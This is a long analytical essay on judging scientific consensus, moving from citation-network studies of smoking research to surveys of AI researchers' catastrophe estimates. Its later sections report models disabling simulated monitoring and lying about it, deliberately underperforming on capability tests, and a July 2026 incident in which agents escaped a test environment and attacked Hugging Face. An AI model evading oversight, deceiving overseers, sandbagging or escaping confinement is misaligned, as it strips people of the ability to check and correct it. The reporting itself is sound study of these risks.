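5. See how the modularity changes over time. If it falls to a low level and stays there, the researchers have probably reached a consensus.

In its standard form, modularity is the share of citations that stay inside a community, minus the share that would if papers cited each other at random. Suppose the papers in two equally large communities make 100 citations in total. At random, about half would stay inside a community. If 90 do, the modularity is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and a reader who knows a paper's community can make a good guess at what it cites. If only 55 do, the modularity is 0.05, and knowing the paper's community barely improves the guess.

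Shwed and Bearman tried the method on claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They found that as consensus forms, the divisions become less important to the structure of the network. They then applied the method to two questions they regarded as contested in 2010, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines are linked to autism.

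*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a later article by Shwed and Bearman (2012), distinguished several patterns. Climate research moved in a spiral, as researchers quickly turned recent answers into new questions in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s moved in a cycle and stayed stuck on old questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat because researchers kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. The vaccine case is a warning that outsiders can keep researchers busy with a question the researchers no longer find interesting.

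By this measure, researchers were still revisiting the same questions in the 1950s, although two official panels had reached a conclusion in 1957. Fisher made roughly the same complaint when he said that later studies only repeated the earlier ones. But a citation network records only who cites whom, so it cannot show that a cohort study had answered an objection to earlier case-control studies.

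The choice of papers also affects the date when experts appear to have agreed. Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, notes that historians have concentrated on two debates: whether smoking causes cancer, in the 1950s and 1960s, and whether passive smoking does, in the 1980s and 1990s. A search for papers on "smoking" and "cancer" would find both debates, so the newer one could make the older question look open again, even if nobody still doubted that smoking causes lung cancer in smokers.

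#### Citations that disagree

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark raised a more basic objection in *Detecting communities through network data* (2012). Shwed and Bearman had counted every citation as friendly, but scientists also cite papers to attack them. Bruggeman and his colleagues extended the method to treat critical citations as negative links, and found that a small proportion of them changed the communities significantly. They argued that without this distinction, the communities are specialized subfields, not opposing sides. They also doubted that two groups who don't cite each other must disagree.

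The smoking dispute shows how this could happen. Fisher's articles were largely about Doll and Hill's work, and Cornfield's group went through the critics' arguments one by one. If they cited each other as often as this suggests, the method could put bitter opponents in the same community. It could also separate a chemist looking for benzpyrene in smoke from a statistician counting deaths among doctors, because they might rarely cite each other even though both thought that cigarettes cause cancer.

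Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the communities were for. They also said that deciding which citations are hostile would require expert judgment, which would make an unbiased measure impossible. They had designed the method to avoid relying on experts.

They are right that hostile citations are hard to identify. A person who already believes that a question is settled may read a cautious citation as support, while a sceptic may read it as criticism. But this difficulty does not show that ignoring hostile citations is harmless. The method is more convincing when it tracks one literature over many years than when it is applied to a single moment, because a field's specialties may stay much the same while its arguments begin and end.

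Modularity can also fall for reasons that have little to do with agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, which covers two decades of research on HIV and AIDS, reports that modularity generally rose over the period but dropped sharply at the end of the 1990s in both journals studied. The drop came just after the journals began to label articles by discipline, which is a more likely cause than sudden agreement among researchers.

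#### Why a court might want such a measure

Outsiders still need a way to check claims of consensus, because experts can disagree about whether their own field agrees. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a US Supreme Court case about sex discrimination, the American Sociological Association filed a brief supporting the workers who sued. Two scholars, Sørensen and Sharkey, later argued that the brief falsely claimed a consensus about the effects of personnel practices. Others replied that the research was more settled than Sørensen and Sharkey had suggested.

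adams and Light therefore tried the citation method on a question that had come before the same court in 2013, whether children of same-sex couples fare differently from other children. Justice Antonin Scalia had said during the hearing that sociologists disagreed considerably. adams and Light found instead that researchers had reached a consensus early in the twenty-first century that there were no differences. They caution that agreement of this kind is not the same thing as being correct, and can change.

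### What an official panel can show

Official panels avoid some of these problems because they have to write down exactly what they agree on. But the date of agreement still varies by organization and by claim. In 1954 the board of the American Cancer Society affirmed only an association between smoking and cancer, while the Public Health Cancer Association advised people to stop smoking to prevent cancer. Proctor adds that cancer authorities in Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and the Netherlands came to similar conclusions. The British and American panels reached their findings on causation at different times between 1957 and 1964.

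A panel usually reports some time after the experts have agreed, because officials must first decide to convene one. Lord Brain had doubted whether the Royal College should advise the public at all, though he did not doubt the evidence. An honest panel's report is therefore evidence that experts had agreed by the time it was published, but they had probably agreed earlier.

Panels can also look more united than they are. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller treats consensus as joint acceptance, in which members agree to let a claim stand as the group's position even if some of them don't believe it. He cites a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about what doses were safe. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought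 the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

The Surgeon General's committee could in principle have done the same, and the missing minutes make this hard to check. But its members left the causes of esophageal cancer and coronary disease open, which they would have had less reason to do if they had mainly wanted to look united and certain. It is also reassuring that outside researchers agreed, because they had no joint statement to protect.

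### The historians' dispute in court

When smokers sued the cigarette companies, the date of the consensus became a legal question. If scientists had proved the danger by the 1950s, the companies had spent decades denying something they should have admitted, but the denials were easier to defend if doctors still had good reason to doubt the danger.

In *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, Proctor describes two arguments that historians helped the tobacco companies make between 1990 and 2002. One was that people had always known cigarettes were harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame for their illnesses. The other was that doctors still had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies acted responsibly in saying that nobody had proof. Proctor testified for the smokers, so the companies' historians might well put their case differently.

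The two arguments can both be true, because a smoker might suspect a danger that scientists have not yet confirmed. But if everyone knew of the danger, it is odd that fewer than half of Americans said so to Gallup in 1954. The polls better support the argument about honest doubts, because someone defending the companies could cite the doctors' answers in 1960. Proctor uses the same answers to show how well the industry's propaganda worked.

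The two sides also have different ideas of proof. Proctor considers a claim proven when several independent kinds of evidence support it and the alternatives have failed. For smoking, he lists population studies, animal experiments, cell damage, and carcinogens in the smoke. He also quotes people who knew the research. Evarts Graham thought in 1953 that the case was proven "beyond any doubt", and Hammond and Horn said much the same a year later. In 1956 Charles Cameron, the medical director of the American Cancer Society, wrote that nobody would have objected to banning spinach if the same evidence had been produced against it.

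According to Proctor, the companies' historians looked instead at whether doctors still had doubts. By that standard, a question stays open as long as a substantial part of the profession is unsure. Proctor says the historians also emphasized the good science that the industry had paid for.

Proctor has the stronger case for the end of the 1950s. A doctor who hasn't followed the research can doubt a result that researchers have good reason to accept, and the companies had been encouraging such doubts since 1954. It would be strange to accept the remaining doubts as proof of the companies' good faith, especially when their own scientists privately didn't share them. But some of Proctor's quotations are too early to settle the matter. Graham was speaking before the first results from cohort studies, and he was describing the importance of his own experiment. A careful doctor could reasonably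 have remained unconvinced in 1953, but this was much harder to justify by 1959, after the fuller cohort results and the reply to Fisher.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

Doctors in the same period also agreed on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, they believed too much stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall thought bacteria caused them. In 1984 he infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. In 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for their work.

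Miller lists several reasons why the mistake lasted. In 1954 a prominent scientist named Palmer published a paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower status than he did. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid. Drug companies also had little interest in a theory that would replace years of patented medicine with one course of antibiotics. These pressures were independent of one another, but they all favoured the same wrong answer.

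Miller argues that a person who can't check a claim may infer that it is true from experts' agreement when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. This means ruling out three other explanations. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a broken watch. They may share a bias or have misleading evidence, and be unlikely ever to notice. Or they may have chosen to agree for some other purpose, as the radiation geneticists did.

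Counting experts is not enough to rule these out. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a thousand people believe whatever their guru tells them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues that a large, varied group is very unlikely to agree by accident if nobody has forced its members to agree.

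Miller thinks Tucker is too optimistic, partly because a consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. Suppose each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, for reasons unrelated to its truth. The chance that all 100 accept it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. From outside, such a result would look like an ordinary scientific consensus with a few dissenters.

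Miller therefore proposes three conditions, which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Shared standards.** The experts use the same basic terms and standards of evidence, so that they really are agreeing on the same thing.
- **Several lines of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
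- **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds and interests.

Miller argues that even when experts have good evidence of several kinds, we still need to check the people behind it. Miller's example is an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and laboratory studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. Then someone discovers that tobacco companies helped to pay for all of the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

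#### Applying the conditions to smoking in 1964

The Surgeon General's committee met the condition of shared standards fairly well. Its members wrote down five criteria for deciding whether an association is causal and applied them to each disease. Not everyone outside the committee accepted such standards. Fisher did not think observational studies could settle the question without better evidence about inhaling and heredity. But Miller does not require complete agreement, and notes that a few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet no one concludes from this that the question is open.

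The evidence on smoking was even more varied. The case-control studies, cohort studies and animal experiments had different weaknesses, so explaining all the results by error would require a different error for almost every kind of study. The committee also openly reported the main contrary evidence, the failed inhalation experiments on animals, as Miller's condition requires.

All ten members of the committee were men, and only one was an epidemiologist. Miller would count this lack of diversity as a weakness, because people with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same alternative explanation. But researchers in Britain and the United States had reached the same conclusion as the committee, and so had scientists inside the cigarette companies, whose interests were very different. A company scientist with an incentive to find cigarettes safe would have been very unlikely to call the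 evidence against them "overwhelming" if it had been poor. By Goldman's test, that one private admission is stronger evidence than many signatures from people who already disliked smoking.

The ulcer consensus did much worse. It relied heavily on one influential paper, and the drug companies stood to gain from the accepted view. The comparison is a little unfair, because Miller chose the ulcer case knowing how it ended. Still, someone in 1964 could have noticed these differences without knowing which consensus would last.

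Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement. Miller points out that people who individually know something may fail to reach a consensus because they misunderstand each other, communicate badly or are personal rivals. In 1960, a poll of the whole medical profession would have hidden that the people who had studied smoking most closely mostly agreed. A wide spread of opinion about AI therefore doesn't show that nobody has good evidence. To find out, one has to look at who holds which view and what they base it on.

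## How far apart AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe are

AI Impacts, a research organization, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The third survey, by Grace and colleagues in 2023, found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

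The median researcher in the fourth survey put the chance of such a disaster at 10%. The mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2% in 2023. Some researchers saw slightly different versions of the question. Across all versions, the 1,489 people who answered gave a mean of 18.2%. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. The most worried quarter of researchers probably put the chance of a catastrophe at about 50% on average. If the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, the remaining 26% must have averaged about 52% for the overall mean to be 18.2%.

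The doubling of the median in a little over a year overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. In the fourth survey, if about 15 of the 1,489 people had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median had also been 5% on similar questions in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that those surveys covered only researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences.

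The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who agreed with both figures, and who gave slow progress a 75% chance and rapid progress a 25% chance, would put the overall risk at 4%. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament run by the institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

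People who work on preventing such disasters give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people who planned to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome and deadline | Response rate | Median | Mean | Spread |
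|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 authors at six AI venues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; one version of the question set a 100-year limit | About 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 51% gave at least 10%; 26% gave at least 25% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 authors at the same six venues | Same outcome; no deadline | 15% | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 100% |
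| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity; by 2100 | — | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | — | — |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent disempowerment; before 2100 | — | 25% | 34% | — |

These medians run from 2% to 25%, partly because the definitions of catastrophe differ. A future in which machines rule and nobody dies would count for the summit's attendees but not for the institute's panel, while a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, and from which the survivors recovered, would count only for the panel.

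The choice of respondents probably explains much of the rest. Few people would attend a summit on existential security if they thought the risk was tiny. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Harvard University, where organizers asked people who had come to an event on the subject a slightly altered version of Grace's question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. They also answered more than two years after Grace's researchers and chose from ranges instead of typing a number, but self-selection is likely a large part of the difference.

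Answers vary more within a single survey than between any of these groups. The estimates of a typical AI safety leader and a typical AI researcher differ by a factor of two or three, while those of two researchers from the same conference may differ by a factor of fifty.

### Small changes in wording

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances in general, 10% for the version about disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the version limited to the next 100 years.

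These answers are inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two, yet it got the higher median. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups alike. Perhaps the words "inability to control" brought a particular scenario to mind and made the outcome seem more likely.

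In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on common criticisms of the surveys, Katja Grace treats the different versions of the question as a strength. She argues that a risk of 5% within 100 years implies a risk of at least 5% over all time. Since the median answer to every version was at least 5%, she concludes that the typical researcher sees at least that much risk.

Her conclusion is reasonable, but her argument works only if people answer consistently. By the same logic, the 10% median for loss of control means that the general risk must be at least 10%, yet the people who saw the general question gave a median of 5%. The surveys are good evidence that the typical researcher would answer about 5% or 10%, but they don't show which is closer to what the researcher believes.

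Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In the fourth survey, researchers gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their date was 2098. HLMI could presumably do every occupation too, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey is not sure of the reason, but thinks the different definitions and phrasing may contribute.

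AI Impacts lists this kind of inconsistency first among the serious weaknesses of its work. It also notes that when experts' predictions vary so widely, most of the predictions must be fairly inaccurate, although the experts' combined judgment could still be good.

AI Impacts also admits that nobody knows which disasters the respondents had in mind. It suspects that literal extinction, as opposed to disempowerment, accounts for only a small part of the probability. Many journalists missed this and reported a chance of extinction, which the researchers had not estimated separately. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that all said, in some form, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

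### Whether worried researchers reply more often

Nine out of ten people who received the fourth survey did not answer it. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts replied to this criticism before it published the fourth survey, so its evidence comes mostly from 2023, when the response rate was 15%. It says low response rates are normal for large surveys. In a review of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%.

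A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so the other evidence matters more. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. AI Impacts also offered $50 for taking part, which gave people with no interest in the topic a reason to reply.

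Jerome Cornfield asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the findings on smoking, and the same approach works here. Suppose only 10% of the researchers invited to the fourth survey would have put the risk at 10% or more. For that group to supply 51% of the answers, about half of its members would have had to reply, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Such a large difference is hard to believe, given how vague the invitation was.

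A milder bias is more plausible and would still matter. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about a third of the people invited, not half. The true median would then be below 10%, but about a third of the field would still put the chance of a permanent disaster at 10% or more.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said it was a particular interest, which limits how many committed safety researchers can be in the sample. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

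This is strong evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5% figure, but it also makes the figure less informative. The lowest option on the scale gives "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% may partly be what people answer when they have no firm view but don't want to rule catastrophe out. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, though some of them may have thought about it because they were already worried.

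Women responded to the survey at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would make the survey's estimates of these risks slightly too low.

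AI Impacts knows little about why people decline to take part. In 2024 it gave them a link where they could explain, but only 12 people used it, too few to represent the nearly 18,000 who declined. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent harm they expected this kind of research to cause, such as drawing attention away from present-day problems.

Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the fourth survey, because these companies publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Company researchers know the newest systems best, and several have said publicly that they are very worried. But they also have a financial stake in the technology, and those who speak out may not be typical of their colleagues.

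### Round numbers and tiny probabilities

Critics also suspect that people who answer "5%" may mean a much smaller chance. Most people rarely have to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and asking for a percentage encourages them to give a whole number.

Karger and colleagues reported an experiment in 2023 that gives this worry some support. They told respondents the odds of some unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who saw the usual question. A change of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

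AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results. A respondent who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole-number percentage would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also gave answers far above 5%, and someone who answered "50%" is unlikely to have meant a tiny number. AI Impacts adds that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

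These are good replies to the idea that people type the wrong number, but they are less convincing if respondents have no settled number to report. In that case, a percentage box may push their answers up and a comparison with lightning may push them down, and neither would be their real estimate. Another research team could test this fairly cheaply by giving both forms of the question to a random sample of AI researchers.

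### The organization behind the surveys

AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, and some critics suspect that it designs its surveys to please funders who share that community's concerns. Grace agrees that it is reasonable to ask about funding, but says that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She also says that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it on purpose.

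Outsiders can check some of Grace's work more easily than her motives. AI Impacts publishes its questions, and a peer-reviewed journal published the nearly identical 2016 survey. In 2022, AI Impacts also sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is well known for its warnings about AI. The choice of name and logo made no clear difference to how many people replied, but Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

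A sponsor's views could still affect the results through the choice of topic. Nearly all survey respondents who are asked for the probability of human extinction will give one, including those who would never have raised the subject themselves.

### When researchers name their own worries

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked about 4,260 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. Researchers who named something else may also worry about catastrophe, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the AI Impacts surveys. It could still easily be misquoted as proof that AI researchers aren't worried about catastrophe.

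AI Impacts thinks the University College London survey used weaker methods than its own survey did. Only 4% of the people invited replied, and the organizers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. But the two results would be compatible even if both surveys were perfect, because asking people for their main worry doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. A homeowner may worry most about a leaking roof and still think there is a 2% chance that the house will burn down one day.

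AI Impacts found the same pattern in its fourth survey, where the median respondent gave a 10% chance of disaster but more respondents were concerned about misinformation than about powerful AI with badly set goals. It asked how concerned people should be about various problems over the next thirty years. Substantial or extreme concern was deserved, according to 83% of respondents, for AI making it easier to spread false information. For large-scale manipulation of public opinion the figure was 77%, and for powerful AI with badly set goals it was 46%.

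Still, the 3% figure should make readers a little less confident about what the probabilities mean. A 10% chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power would be worse than almost any other problem AI could cause. Some researchers may rank it lower because they think it is far off or can't see what to do about it. Others may not believe the number they gave firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about.

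### Estimates from named individuals

Individual estimates became much more common in the news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he called the risk from current models low.

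Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A Google DeepMind research scientist put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

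Other estimates were higher. In August, Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reported that members of the AI Futures Project, a small research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10–30%. In October, Irving repeated his estimate of about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Scripps News that he considers the death of every human the most likely outcome.

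Some experts avoid numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 30%. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects this kind of prediction. She told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

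Journalists sometimes change an estimate when they report it. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the chance of extinction "this decade" at more than 10%, which sounds like it means by about 2030. Further down, the article correctly gives Hubinger's timeframe as the next decade, or by about 2036.

These statements are not a poll, and averaging them would be misleading. Most came within a few weeks of one another, in response to the same resignation, and reporters have more reason to quote a researcher who expects disaster than one who doesn't. Well-known people have also given estimates below 0.01%, but these got less attention that month.

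The same problem affects a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving and the DeepMind scientist gave their estimates in these interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had released 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. Palisade says the group is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and a disproportionate number worked on safety teams.

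The interviews show that some people with inside knowledge of these companies take the risk of extinction seriously, but not how many of their colleagues agree. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

### Polls since the summer of 2026

All the surveys in the table took place before July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to an investigation that SMARTmania describes. The answers to AI Impacts' fourth survey were about a year and a half old by then. Researchers may have changed their minds, but no large survey has asked them for a probability of catastrophe since.

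The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% thought it not at all plausible. But 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected a bad one.

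These figures are not directly comparable with those from the earlier surveys, because "very plausible" does not specify a probability and a "major risk" need not be a risk of extinction. One researcher might call a 5% chance very plausible, while another might use the phrase only for a chance of at least 50%.

Questions about the pace of development are slightly easier to compare. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. But even if the poll's 103 respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, chance could easily move that figure by nine points either way, so the difference is too small to show that the summer's events changed anyone's mind. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving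 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the Cybernews poll, with respondents who wanted to stop development added to those who wanted to slow it.

In the largest poll on extinction after the Hugging Face attack, the polling company Public First surveyed about 2,100 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Coxon's resignation. Kommersant's *Politico* article reports that 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity, made up of 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate.

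## What AI experts disagree about, and why

AI experts probably disagree most about extinction. They agree much more about how current systems behave and about the need for safety research.

### Where agreement ends

Experts largely accept that present AI systems sometimes deceive people or get around restrictions in tests, because many experiments have shown it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models did worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would restrict their use. Leading models can often recognize that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

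Experts disagree about what these experiments mean for the future. The models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities they would need to permanently escape human control. But their judgment relied on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

Most experts also expect AI to cause serious harm. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. The experts and superforecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

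This threshold is far below extinction, since a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts did, although superforecasters have tended to give very low figures for extinction. Someone can doubt that AI will wipe out humanity and still expect it to do a lot of damage.

Agreement is fairly wide on safety research too. Portfolio reports that 72% of researchers in AI Impacts' fourth survey wanted more of it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least about a fifth of the experts must therefore have agreed with both statements.

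AI researchers disagree about how fast AI development should proceed. AI Impacts asked them which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current pace, and 34% slower progress. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9% since the previous survey. It is not surprising that researchers find more safety research easier to support than a slowdown. More safety research takes nothing away from most of them and may pay some of their salaries, whereas a slowdown would affect their own work.

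### Three attempts to say what experts agree on

No official panel has reached a verdict on AI catastrophe like the one the Surgeon General's committee reached on smoking. The nearest counterpart is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs its writing team of more than 30 people. Over 30 countries and international organizations, including the European Union and the United Nations, nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Senior researchers, AI companies and civil society groups also comment, and the writers decide which suggestions to accept.

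Like the 1964 committee, the writers review existing research and do none of their own. But Luther Terry, the Surgeon General, had excluded anyone with a public position on smoking from the committee. A similar rule would have excluded Bengio, who has argued publicly that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser. The organizers instead tried to balance the report by involving more than 100 experts from many countries.

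Bengio and colleagues conclude that people would lose control of AI only if three conditions were all met: systems were capable of undermining human control, they tended to use those abilities harmfully, and people deployed them where they had the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues see progress in the relevant abilities, but say there is too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour will lead to a loss of control. They give no probability for it and recommend no policies.

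The International AI Safety Report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of its chair. All ten members of the 1964 committee on smoking endorsed its findings, but the AI report can't be treated as an endorsement by each of its roughly one hundred contributors.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says only that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". The 2025 edition used the same words but also described three groups of experts. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. The 2026 edition no longer lists those who consider it likely as a separate group. This may just be tighter editing, since the report still says that some experts find human extinction plausible.

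Singapore's government first hosted a meeting on AI safety in 2025. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), acknowledged that experts lacked a consensus on how likely loss of control is, but its contributors agreed on what researchers should study. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). They included academics, people from government safety institutes, and staff of competing American and Chinese companies.

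The 2026 edition records agreement that research should cover four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. It also says that AI behaviour that undermines human control has become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". But it stresses that the consensus is about research priorities and is "not a policy document". It says companies and countries can agree on a research agenda because doing so puts them at little or no competitive disadvantage. The agreement is impressive given who took part, but the contributors chose a subject on which agreement is relatively easy, and people who think AI safety is a waste of time were unlikely to attend.

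The 2026 Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is the only one of the three that produced numbers. 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They answered anonymously, read one another's reasons after each round, and could then change their answers. This process helps remove disagreements caused by misunderstanding a question.

The panel gave an average 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures only the uncertainty in that average, so individual experts could be much further apart. Even assuming practical safety measures, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and five of them more than 10%. Those five include environmental harm and unemployment,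 which few people mean when they talk about AI catastrophe.

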